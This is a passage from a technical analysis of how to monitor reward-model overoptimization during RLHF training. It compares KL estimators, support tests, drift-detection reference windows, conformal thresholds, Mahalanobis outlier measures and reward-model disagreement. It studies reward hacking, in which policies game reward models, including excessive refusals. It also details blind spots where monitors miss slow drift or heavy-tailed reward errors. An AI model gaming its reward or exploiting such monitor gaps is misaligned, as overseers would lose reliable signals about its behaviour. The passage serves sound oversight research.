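Over the policy's outputs r averages 1, so the extra terms don't change the expected result, but they make every sample's contribution zero or positive. In the example, K3 has a standard error of about 6% of the true value with the same 512 outputs. It loses its advantage when the policy has moved far. Once the mean has moved by 10, r is practically zero for any output likely to be sampled, and K3 gives about 49 nats instead of 50, while K1 has a standard error of about 0.4 nats. K3 is therefore better for comparing neighbouring checkpoints, but K1 is better for measuring the distance from the start.

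Rounding adds a further error when two policies are almost equal. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that computing two sets of log-probabilities separately and then subtracting them can erase a small difference. K1 and K3 are both vulnerable, especially in low-precision number formats, so an estimate of zero between neighbouring checkpoints doesn't prove that the policy didn't change. The paper examines only the arithmetic and does not measure how much the error matters in real training.

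Logged KL values are also easy to misread because some researchers report KL per response and others per token. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned several safety-trained models on school mathematics and found that their helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token, or about 60 nats for a 200-token answer. This figure comes from later fine-tuning on another task, so it isn't a suitable alarm level for a reward-model run.

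Measured drift also depends on which policy it is measured from. The sample monitoring code in *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) puts two logged quantities into the same history, with a single warning level of 0.5. In TRL, the open-source training library the code is written for, one quantity measures the distance from the anchor and the other measures the distance between successive policies. In the one-direction example, these distances would be 50 and 0.0002 after 500 updates.

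### What KL divergence misses

Even a perfect estimate of KL divergence wouldn't show whether the reward model still works, partly because KL divergence fully includes harmless changes of style. In Lambert's comparison of answers from models before and after preference tuning, the earlier answers tend to be a single block of prose, while the later ones keep the same facts but put a definition first and add headings and numbered lists. If a policy starts 90% of its answers with a heading and its anchor did so 1% of the time, this habit alone contributes 3.8 nats. That is slightly more than the 3.6 nats from picking the best of 100 outputs with the reward model, even though the reward model may still judge the content as well as before.

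Conversely, a small average can hide large changes on a few prompts. If the divergence is 0.05 nats on 990 prompts and 20 nats on the other ten, the average is only about 0.25 nats. Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that limiting the average still allows the policy to change a great deal on the prompts relevant to the task. A monitor can detect these changes with fairly little extra computation by recording the divergence for each prompt and checking the largest values, although each prompt then needs several samples.

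The same thing happens within a single answer. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL divergence. More than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence in one version, and more than 98% in the other, which had tighter limits on its updates. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains in accuracy. Inserting the base model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gains. An average over all tokens would dilute the few changes that affect accuracy this much.

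KL divergence, in the direction usually computed, also gives little weight to what the policy has stopped writing, because it averages over what the policy writes now. If 5% of the anchor's answers contained a warning and the policy drops all such answers, leaving the relative frequencies of the others unchanged, the divergence is only 0.05 nats. A reward model that undervalues warnings could cause this loss without any visible rise in KL.

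A policy could gain a large amount of false reward while barely increasing its KL divergence from the anchor. Suppose an output has a mistaken reward of 10,000 and a probability of one in a billion under the anchor. If the policy writes it once in 1,000 answers, the average reward rises by 10, while the divergence is only about 0.013 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, in which extreme values are relatively common. Such errors may be unusual in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. But results on familiar prompts are weak evidence about the strange outputs a policy may find late in training.

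### Tokens the reward-training data would not produce

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, checked whether each output resembles the answers used to train the reward model. This is a more direct approach than measuring distance from the initial policy.

Their test uses a second model to estimate how likely each token in an answer would be in the reward-training data, given the prompt and the answer so far. If even one token has zero probability in its context, the answer counts as unsupported. The idea is that after such a token, the rest of the answer continues from unfamiliar text, so the reward model's errors can accumulate.

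To get these probabilities with little extra computation, the researchers kept the language model's next-token prediction layer when they converted the model into a reward model. They then trained it to predict rewards and next tokens at the same time, giving next-token prediction a weight of 0.01. The accuracy of the rewards hardly changed. Because a neural network almost never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, they treated anything below 0.0001 as zero.

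The experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 57,000 comparisons. The researchers used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. They started the policy from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, and trained it with PPO and no KL penalty. They paired each answer the policy wrote during training with the initial model's answer to the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model and the gold model ranked the same answer higher.

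The share of unsupported answers grew during training. On supported pairs, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported pairs, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper's main text calls 75.91% an average, but its appendix lists both figures as the results of one of three runs:

| Run | Supported pairs | Unsupported pairs | Difference |
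|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 points |

The averages over the three runs are 74.1% and 59.8%. The difference appears in every run, but the headline figures come from the run where it was largest.

These figures give a rough estimate of how overall agreement falls as the share of unsupported answers rises. If agreement within each group stays at the headline values, overall agreement is 74% when 10% of the answers are unsupported and 65% when about 61% are. Under that assumption, agreement could stay above 65% even with a large share of unsupported answers. The assumption is doubtful, however, because unsupported answers late in a run may be much stranger than early ones.

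Some of the rise in unsupported answers could come from length alone, because longer answers have more chances to include a token below the threshold. If each token has a 0.1% chance of falling below it, about 10% of 100-token answers will be unsupported, compared with about 39% of 500-token answers. Dai and colleagues report that the PPO policy's answers grew close to the maximum length during training. They also found that the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply as overoptimization set in, but this count grows with length too. Dividing it by the number of tokens would help correct for length.

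Timing may also explain part of the drop in agreement. Unsupported answers were more common late in training, when the policy had already learned to score well with the reward model. By then, the reward model probably scored the policy's answer above the initial one in most pairs, so agreement would fall whenever the gold model scored the policy's recent answers lower than the initial ones, for whatever reason. A cleaner experiment would compare supported and unsupported answers of similar length from the same checkpoint.

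The choice of 0.0001 has only indirect support. Dai and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.001 down to 0.0000001 in a training method that penalizes unsupported tokens. The three middle values worked well, and the two extremes slowed improvement. This shows that the training method isn't very sensitive to the threshold. However, Dai and colleagues did not report how the threshold affects agreement on supported and unsupported pairs.

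The agreement figures also rely on a gold model instead of people. In a separate check, the researchers used GPT-4o to imitate human judges. The ordinary PPO policy won 51% of comparisons against the initial model after 79 updates and 47% after 158, although its reward kept rising. This is further evidence of overoptimization, but it doesn't show whether the unsupported answers were the ones the reward model misjudged.

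Even a perfect version of the test would miss some failures. A policy that just gives long answers more often may never use an unsupported token. The test may also miss repetition, because language models often give a word a high probability once it has appeared several times in a row. Lambert gives an answer that repeats "JavaScript" over and over as an example of overoptimized output. Support also doesn't guarantee reliability, since the reward model was wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

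How often new tokens appear probably also depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* finds that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes probability among tokens the base model already considered likely. *Rebellious Student* (2026) studies a method designed to encourage exploration. On 30 hard mathematics prompts, that method made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as the alternatives did. Both papers measure support relative to the base model, not the reward model's training data, but they suggest that a support test would react very differently depending on the training method.

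### Distance from checked outputs

The best argument for the support test is the result Dai and colleagues got by building it into training. Their method gives a low value to unsupported tokens and doesn't change the values of other tokens. Policies trained this way could move further from their starting point while the gold score kept rising, whereas policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty overoptimized at shorter distances. Distance from the starting point was evidently a poor guide to where the reward model would fail.

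A monitor should therefore track how far the policy's outputs have moved from those on which the reward model has been validated, meaning that its preferences agreed often enough with trusted labels it didn't train on. Presence in the training data isn't enough, because a reward model can misjudge even the kinds of answers it trained on.

The normal example shows how this differs from distance to the start. Suppose the initial policy has a mean of 0, and people have checked the reward model on outputs from that policy and from an older one with a mean of 4. A new policy with a mean of 5 is 12.5 nats from the start but only 0.5 nats from the older policy. Another new policy, with a mean of −3, is 4.5 nats from the start and no closer to any checked outputs. The policy with a mean of −3 looks safer by the usual measure, but there is less evidence that the reward model works on its outputs.

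This distance can also shrink when the policy stays the same. If people label a sample of the current policy's answers and the reward model's scores match their labels, those answers join the checked set. If the scores don't match, this reveals the problem directly, and developers may need to retrain the reward model or reweight its training data. Between checks, monitoring has to rely on an approximation, such as the support test or a distance in the reward model's internal space, and the quality of any approximation is limited by the set of outputs it starts from.

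## Choosing what to compare the outputs with

A reference set for monitoring a training run has four obvious sources: the outputs used to train the reward model, outputs sampled from the starting policy, the policy's recent outputs, and a growing pool of all its outputs so far. The choice can change the result greatly. In the main example below, the same policy is 10 standard deviations from its starting outputs and 0.2 from its recent ones.

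Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, survey ways of detecting change in unlabelled data streams and sort reference sets by how they change as new data arrive. A fixed window holds the same samples until someone resets it. A sliding window keeps its length but moves forward with the stream, and a growing window keeps its starting point and adds every new sample. The reference can also be implicit, with a model trained on the familiar data replacing the data. The support test of Dai and colleagues, for example, uses a next-token predictor in place of the reward-training answers.

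### Fixed references

Comparing the policy's outputs with the reward model's training outputs tests whether the policy still writes the kind of answer the reward model learned from. Without labels, a detector can hardly get closer to testing whether the reward model is still reliable. But a team that downloads somebody else's reward model may not get its training data. The training set may also be too broad to reveal drift. If it mixes answers from several models to many kinds of prompt, the policy's answers to one kind of prompt can change greatly and still resemble something in the set.

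Comparing with the starting policy's outputs measures how far the policy has moved since the run began. Collecting 5,120 of these outputs takes only about as much sampling as ten updates with 512 outputs each, and the team can choose the prompts. But the reward model may not be reliable on the starting policy's outputs, and a large distance from them may be harmless. As a precaution, the team can have people label a sample of these outputs before the run and check that the reward model's scores match the labels.

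An implicit reference saves storage, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hinder and colleagues trained five kinds of outlier and density model on the first 100 samples of synthetic streams. Most needed fairly strong drift before they performed well, and Hinder and colleagues advise against them in their survey. But 100 samples is very little, so this is weak evidence against using a language model trained on tens of thousands of answers.

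### A sliding window measures speed

Suppose again that each output is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and that each update raises the policy's mean by 0.02. A sliding-window monitor, which compares each batch with the batch from 10 updates earlier, will measure a difference of 0.2 at updates 20, 200 and 500. This difference shows how fast the policy is moving, but not how far it has moved since training began. A monitor that compares each batch with the starting policy will measure a difference of 10 after 500 updates.

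This makes it very hard to choose an alarm threshold for slow drift. With 512 outputs per batch, the difference between two batch means has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.2 is well above the noise. An alarm set at 0.15 would fire early in every run that moves at this speed, including the healthy ones. The natural response is to raise the threshold above the run's normal speed, say to 0.5, but then steady drift will almost never trigger the alarm.

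A longer lag doesn't solve this. With a lag of 100 updates, the reading is 2.0, but it still stays constant from update 100 onwards. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid ones. A large window makes slow drift easier to distinguish from noise, but the reading is still the same after 200 updates of drift as after 500.

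The reading can even fall as the problem gets worse. With the KL penalty from the earlier example, the steps shrink as the mean approaches its final value of 10. If the first step is 0.02, the mean reaches about 6.3 by update 500, while the 10-update reading drops from 0.2 to 0.07.

A sliding window may detect nothing when training changes the proportions of familiar answers. Hinder and colleagues call this change gradual drift, in which samples come from both an old and a new distribution with changing probabilities. They distinguish it from incremental drift, in which the distribution itself changes smoothly. If the share of long answers rises steadily from 50% to 90% over 400 updates, it rises by only one percentage point over 10 updates, which is less than the comparison's standard error of about three points.

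A sliding window is good at catching sudden jumps. If a faulty batch moves the mean by 0.5 in one update, the 10-update reading rises from 0.2 to about 0.68 and stays there for ten updates, above the alarm threshold of 0.5. If the outputs are instead compared with those of the starting policy, the same jump at update 400 changes the reading from 8.0 to 8.5, which is easy to overlook on a chart that was already rising.

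Experiments on other kinds of data fit this account. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tests a detector that uses a trailing window and finds that its delay depends on how abrupt a change is, not on its size. The detector caught an abrupt step within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to detect slow changes. It missed two of the slow changes entirely in some runs, one in 22% of them and the other in 26%.

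Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used both a moving and a fixed reference in work for the online retailer Trendyol. On public benchmark streams, they compared each window of 5,000 samples with the previous 5,000. In three kinds of stream, one of their tests signalled drift around every change point and not in between. They also added artificial drift to a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows and compared 50 successive blocks with a fixed sample from before the drift. When the drift was strong, their best test's reading had a correlation of about 0.94 with the drift's true size, for both sudden and gradual drift, and it fell whenever the old behaviour returned. When the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the same test detected nothing.

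The moving reference responded to changes in the outputs, while the fixed reference responded to how far the outputs were from it. But Pullu and colleagues never ran both references on the same data, so we can't tell from their results which would have detected a given drift sooner.

### A growing pool absorbs the change

Comparing a new output with all earlier outputs in the run tests whether it is unlike any of them. But changed outputs join the comparison pool and make later ones look ordinary, a problem known as contamination.

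Suppose the pool starts with 5,120 ordinary outputs, and the policy then changes so abruptly that every later output has a higher novelty score than all of them. The monitor ranks each new output by the share of the pool that scores below it, which averages 0.5 when nothing has changed. The first changed output gets a rank of 1. Once k changed outputs have joined the pool, a new one outranks all the ordinary outputs and, on average, half of the changed ones, so its expected rank is

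(5,120 + k/2) / (5,120 + k).

With 512 outputs per update, the rank falls to 0.75 after ten updates and to 0.55 after 90, although the policy remains just as abnormal. The calculation splits the rank into contributions from before and after the change, as *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) does in its proofs.

Slow drift gives a more striking result. If the mean has moved steadily from 0 to d, the pool's mean is d/2 and its variance is 1 + d²/12, because the pool now includes every stage of the journey. The policy's distance from the pool's mean, in the pool's own standard deviations, is therefore

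(d/2) / √(1 + d²/12).

This cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73, however far the policy drifts. The table gives the readings for the policy that moves 0.02 per update, with each distance in standard deviations of the reference set.

| Update | From the starting policy | From 10 updates earlier | From everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.42 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 1.64 |
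| 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 1.71 |

An alarm set at 2 standard deviations would never fire with the growing pool.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows contamination in a simulation where the data change at step 300. The average rank jumps and then slides back towards 0.5 with a growing pool, but stays high with a fixed reference. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) notes that the effect is strongest when the change comes early, because changed samples soon make up much of the pool. A training run is close to the worst case, since the policy starts to change at the first update.

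Even a period of normal data may not help enough. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran tests of this type 50 times with a harmful shift at the start and 50 times with the shift a little later. The tests did better with the later shift, but they detected it in only a small fraction of runs, even though the shift cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

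People use growing pools partly because they make false alarms easier to control. When nothing has changed, the ranks behave like independent draws. Repeated comparison with one fixed set makes the ranks dependent, which requires a correction that conformal tests built on a fixed reference provide. A growing pool is a poor choice for measuring slow drift, but it may also help find individual outputs worth reading, such as the first to use a new trick for raising the reward.

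### The objection to a fixed reference

Training is meant to change the outputs, so a detector with a fixed reference may flag everything eventually. In the example, a detector whose threshold passes 95% of the starting policy's outputs flags 64% of outputs at update 100 and practically all of them by update 250. After that, the share of flagged outputs can't rise further, so the detector can't distinguish a mean of 5 from a mean of 10.

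Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe the same problem for classifiers. Detectors that use only unlabelled data respond even to changes that don't affect the classifier, and these false alarms waste labelling effort. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* likewise finds that the tests it studies don't generally separate harmful shifts from benign ones.

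The objection is correct about yes-or-no flags on individual outputs. It is weaker against a measured distance, which in the example keeps rising from 5 to 10 after the flags stop being useful. Its strength also depends on the reference set. If people have checked the reward model on the outputs in that set, a large distance means that the policy has moved away from the checked outputs. That is a good reason to label some new outputs, even if the change turns out to be an improvement.

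Switching to a sliding window would reduce the number of alarms, but only because it stops measuring the distance. *WATCH*, a paper on monitoring deployed models, proposes a compromise in which the monitor adapts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes. In a training run, however, every step of a long drift could be mild. A monitor that adapts to each step would need a firm limit on its total adaptation, or it would have the same weakness as a sliding window.

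A detector still needs labels to tell good changes from bad ones. The team should decide when to move the reference forward based on new evidence that the reward model works, not on the number of alarms.

### Matching prompts and sampling settings

Comparing two sets of outputs measures drift only if the policy is the main thing that differs between them. Suppose answers containing code have an average novelty score of 3 and other answers have an average of 1. If 20% of the reference prompts are requests for code but 40% of the current prompts are, the average score rises from 1.4 to 1.8 even if the policy hasn't changed.

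Pullu and colleagues had a similar problem. One of their tests raised an alarm at all 50 positions, before and after the drift began. They traced the alarms to two columns of identifiers, which differed between the reference sample and the current blocks by about 0.20 on the test's scale, while the drift itself contributed about 0.06. They suspect the columns differed because the reference was the first 10,000 rows of one table, while the current sample was the first 20,000 rows of each block. The columns also have a very large number of distinct values, and they haven't yet separated the two effects.

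The best solution for a training run is to have every checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts. This also makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences between prompts cancel. If the prompt accounts for 80% of the variance in the novelty score, using the same 512 prompts for both checkpoints instead of different ones reduces the standard error of the difference from about 0.06 to 0.03. The reward model's training outputs usually come with their prompts, so the policy can answer those too, provided it is not training on them.

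Comparing outputs within each type of prompt also helps. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from income prediction in which a change affects about 10% of the people in the data. Overall accuracy barely changes, but accuracy for that group drops visibly. The paper's method needs labels, but the same arithmetic applies to novelty scores. If the mean score shifts by one standard deviation on 10% of 512 prompts, the overall mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.6 standard errors. Within the affected group, the shift is about five standard errors. But using more groups means making more comparisons, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

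Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Temperature controls how random a language model's choices are, and a lower temperature favours the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the rarer one appears only about 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. A reference sampled at one temperature will therefore differ from outputs sampled at another, even if the same policy produced both. Differences in the maximum length, the system prompt or any rule that cuts answers short can have a similar effect. Outputs written by other models, as in most reward-training data, can't match the policy's outputs on all of these settings, so the team should measure the difference at the first update and not count it as drift.

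As with the support test, length alone can raise a novelty score, so it makes sense to compare answers of similar length. But if the policy is learning to write longer answers because the reward model overvalues them, matching on length hides that change. The monitor should therefore match on length for the novelty score and track average length separately.

### Held-out outputs and the size of the set

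The outputs used to build a detector can't also be used to measure how it scores familiar outputs. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, gives every stored output a distance of zero from itself. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the standard remedy of randomly dividing the familiar data, building the detector on one part and calibrating it on the other. With language models, it is safer to divide the data by prompt, so that all answers to the same prompt stay in the same part.

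Bad outputs in the calibration part make the detector less sensitive. Suppose 5% of it consists of a kind of answer that the reward model rates incorrectly, and that these answers have the highest novelty scores. A threshold that passes 98% of the set will fall among their scores and catch only about 40% of new answers of the same kind. Deleting all the high scorers would cause false alarms, because some of them are legitimate. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring samples, such as 50, and remove only those confirmed to be bad.

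The team can then measure false alarms by running the detector on data with no drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses 500 harmless scores as its reference and runs its whole procedure on 50 streams without a shift. For a training run, the team can do the equivalent by freezing the starting policy and sampling a long series of batches from it. A low false-alarm rate applies only to runs of about the same length as the test.

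How large the reference should be depends on its use:

- To estimate an average, 100 outputs give a standard error of 0.1, which is five updates of drift in the example. With 5,120 outputs it is 0.014, less than one update. This error is the same at every checkpoint, so sampling more from the policy doesn't reduce it.
- To flag single outputs by rank, the set must be larger than the rarity of the event. Bashari and colleagues note that the smallest possible p-value shrinks only as the set grows. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 needs at least 999 reference outputs.
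- To compare whole distributions, a standard bound that Shaer and colleagues use gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for 500 outputs and 2 points for 5,000, at 95% confidence. The margin applies to the share of outputs below any given score.

Shaer and colleagues found that their fixed-reference test beat tests with growing pools once the reference had more than about 500 samples. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of the reference limits the chance of detecting a shift for any test that makes no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. Generating a few thousand outputs from the starting policy takes little compute compared with the training run, so there is little reason to stop at 500. Human labels are much more expensive, so a set of checked outputs will often have to be smaller.

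### Reading a fixed and a recent reference together

A monitor can compare current outputs with a fixed reference to measure how far the policy has drifted, and with a recent one to measure how fast it is drifting, using the same prompts and novelty score for both. The second comparison adds little computation because the monitor samples the current outputs only once.

If the recent reading jumps while the fixed reading is still low, the likely causes are a faulty batch, a change in settings or a sudden new behaviour, and someone should check the latest outputs immediately. If the fixed reading climbs while the recent reading stays at its usual level, the policy is drifting steadily, and the team should label a sample before the distance gets much larger. A high fixed reading with a recent reading near zero means that the policy has settled far from the reference. The reward model could still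 be wrong about most of the policy's current outputs, even though the chart may look stable.

Sethi and Kantardzic describe a 2008 method, Paired Learners, that also uses two references. It trains a stable model on all past data and a reactive model on a recent chunk, and signals drift when their accuracies differ too often. Because the stable model keeps learning from new data, slow drift would gradually contaminate it, a problem that a fixed reference avoids.

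*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that each common type of window has patterns of change it can't detect, and that a combination of detectors misses only what all of them miss. The analysis assumes unlimited data and counts any difference, however small, as a detection. In practice, detectors always have a threshold, so slow drift has to be detected mainly by comparing outputs with the fixed reference.

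## Setting a threshold at one checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the monitor uses the novelty scores of a batch of outputs to determine whether to raise an alarm. It can test for single outputs that are very unlike the reference set, or for a shift in the batch as a whole. The two tests detect different changes, so each needs its own threshold.

### Unusual outputs and shifted batches

Suppose the reference outputs' novelty scores are known to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then raises the policy's mean score by 0.2, and the monitor samples 1,000 outputs. A cutoff of 2.33 is exceeded by 1% of reference outputs and about 1.7% of the new ones, so the monitor flags about 17 outputs instead of 10. The standard error of that count is about three, so the rise of seven is only about two standard errors.

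The batch mean has a standard error of 0.032, so the same shift moves it by more than six standard errors. (This would fall to about 4.5 if the monitor had to estimate the reference mean from another 1,000 outputs.) The cutoff would need about 8,700 outputs to give equally strong evidence, because it doesn't measure how far the other 98% of outputs have moved.

Counting outputs above a cutoff works better than testing the batch mean when a new behaviour is rare. If 1% of the outputs are of a new kind that scores 5 and the rest haven't changed, the batch mean rises by only 0.05, or 1.6 standard errors. But with a cutoff that one reference output in 1,000 exceeds, about 11 outputs are flagged instead of the one expected without drift, which would almost never happen by chance. Both tests take little compute once the scores exist, so it makes sense to run both.

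Real novelty scores are rarely normal. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a standard way to set the cutoff for single outputs without that assumption. The monitor compares each new score with the scores of n held-out reference outputs and computes

p = (number of reference scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 reference outputs score at least as high as the new output, its p-value is 0.005. If the new output comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the chance that its p-value is 0.01 or less is at most 1%, whichever detector produced the scores.

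Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend choosing which outputs people should read with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 10%, it flags the ten most unusual outputs if all ten have p-values of 0.001 or less.

Both guarantees concern outputs drawn from the reference distribution. Once the policy has changed at all, none of its outputs come from that distribution, so no flag is false in this statistical sense, even if the reward model judged every flagged answer correctly. The p-values are useful for ranking outputs, but they can't give the rate of false alarms about the reward model.

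### The Mahalanobis outlier measure

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed single-output measure for this kind of training.

1. Train a reward model with an information bottleneck. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and compresses them into 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the reward from those numbers alone. Besides the usual preference loss, the training objective includes a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the compressed representation and a standard normal distribution. The penalty discourages the model from keeping details that don't help to predict people's choices.

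2. Compute the representations of a set of outputs from the supervised model. Record their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

3. For each policy output, with representation s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). If the numbers vary independently, this is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, each in standard deviations. An output that is 3 standard deviations out on one number and 1 on another, and average on the rest, has d² = 10.

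4. Convert d² to a p-value. If the supervised outputs' representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution. With 128 numbers, it averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16, and 1% of outputs exceed 168.

5. Report the share of policy outputs with a p-value below 0.01.

In theory, 1% of an unchanged policy's outputs exceed the cutoff. The actual share may be much higher because the mean and covariance are estimates. If a team estimates them from 1,000 supervised outputs with 128 numbers each, about 14% of fresh supervised outputs will exceed the cutoff even if the data are exactly normally distributed. With 10,000 outputs, the figure is about 1.4%.

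Miao and colleagues also discard supervised outputs far from the centre so that the rest fit a normal distribution better. Discarding them shrinks the covariance, which raises the share further. A simple remedy is to skip the chi-squared step and rank each d² among the d² values of held-out supervised outputs, as in the formula for p above.

Miao and colleagues tracked the measure during training for four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three sets of prompts, and for Llama2-7B on 15 sets. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and rose sharply later.

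To check the measure, they had GPT-4 mark an answer as hacked if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across the four models and 15 datasets, the marked answers lay much further from the supervised outputs than the policy's other answers did. Euclidean and cosine distance separated the two groups poorly in a test on one model and dataset.

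This is good evidence that the measure finds crude failures. But the labels cover only three visible symptoms. A fluent answer that flatters the user or states a falsehood would count as normal, so the check doesn't show whether the measure would catch it. The labels also don't involve the reward, and an answer can be repetitive without the reward model overrating it.

The measure works only in the bottleneck model's representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outputs were more scattered, and outliers often weren't the answers GPT-4 had marked. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck, which keeps what matters for preferences and drops the rest. A team can keep an ordinary reward model for training the policy and use the bottleneck model only as a monitor, as in these experiments. It could train both models on the same comparisons.

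### A sudden event, or steady drift past a cutoff

Miao and colleagues interpret the sharp rise as the onset of reward hacking, but the share of outputs above a cutoff can rise sharply even if the policy drifts at a constant rate.

In this example, the supervised outputs follow a normal distribution in a 128-number representation. Each update moves the policy's mean by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, as in the earlier examples.

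| Update | Distance moved, in standard deviations | Share of outputs with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 200 | 4 | 9% |
| 300 | 6 | 40% |
| 400 | 8 | 86% |
| 500 | 10 | 99% |

On a chart, this run looks stable for 150 updates and then seems to fail abruptly. The flat start comes from the cutoff and the number of dimensions. At update 100, a detector that measured only movement along the direction of drift would flag 37% of outputs at the same 1% level. The Mahalanobis measure flags 2%, because random variation in the other 127 directions hides the shift.

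One way to tell steady drift from a real jump is to redraw the chart with other cutoffs, because a real jump would show up at the same update on every chart. In this example, the share of flagged outputs reaches one half at about update 265 with a 5% cutoff, 320 with a 1% cutoff and 375 with a 0.1% cutoff.

An earlier measure gives some evidence that the rise is partly real. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Cluster Separation Index, which uses the same kind of reward model but no cutoff on distance. It groups the policy's outputs into clusters, multiplies the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest supervised output by the number of outputs in the cluster, and adds up the results. If 400 outputs form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 100 form one at distance 6, the index is 200 + 600 = 800. In a run on prompts asking for help, the index jumped between steps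 600 and 700 and stayed high. A cutoff on distance can't explain that jump, but clustering could, since a few scattered outputs may not count as a cluster until more join them.

A behaviour can also spread quickly without any sudden event. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that token log-probabilities tend to change linearly. If a bad kind of answer starts at 0.1% of outputs and its log-odds rise by 0.03 per update, its share is 2% at update 100, 29% at update 200 and 89% at update 300. The harm arrives quickly, but only after a long period in which a monitor could have detected the trend.

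Miao, Zhang and colleagues propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change. If the index rises by the same amount at every evaluation, that ratio is always 1. If it grows with the square of the number of evaluations, as KL divergence roughly does in unpenalized runs, the ratio starts at 3 and falls towards 2. The rule would never fire in either case, however far the policy drifted, whereas a limit on the index itself eventually would.

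A batch test on the same representations is far more sensitive. The monitor can average the 1,000 representations, then measure the squared distance from that average to μ and multiply it by 1,000. Without drift, the result is about 128, with a standard deviation of 16. In the example, it passes three standard deviations above 128 at around update 11 and is about 4,100 at update 100.

### Disagreement among reward models

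Disagreement among reward models is more directly linked to the reward model's errors. A team trains several reward models on the same comparisons, puts their scores on a common scale and uses the standard deviation of the scores for each output as that output's novelty score. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may differ where they have to extrapolate.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 reward models per task, which differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. Their accuracy on ordinary validation data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. While training a policy on the Reddit summarization task, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement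 fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may have occurred simply because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's answers more alike, and similar answers are harder to rank consistently.

High disagreement seems to be more informative than small differences in disagreement. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models on labels from a gold model. On the supervised model's outputs, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. They then trained a policy to write answers that the first model scored highly and the second scored poorly. On those answers, the correlation was −0.70. The second correlation probably overstates how well disagreement would predict quality in an ordinary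 run, because training favoured answers that the second model scored poorly, and a poor score is itself evidence of poor quality.

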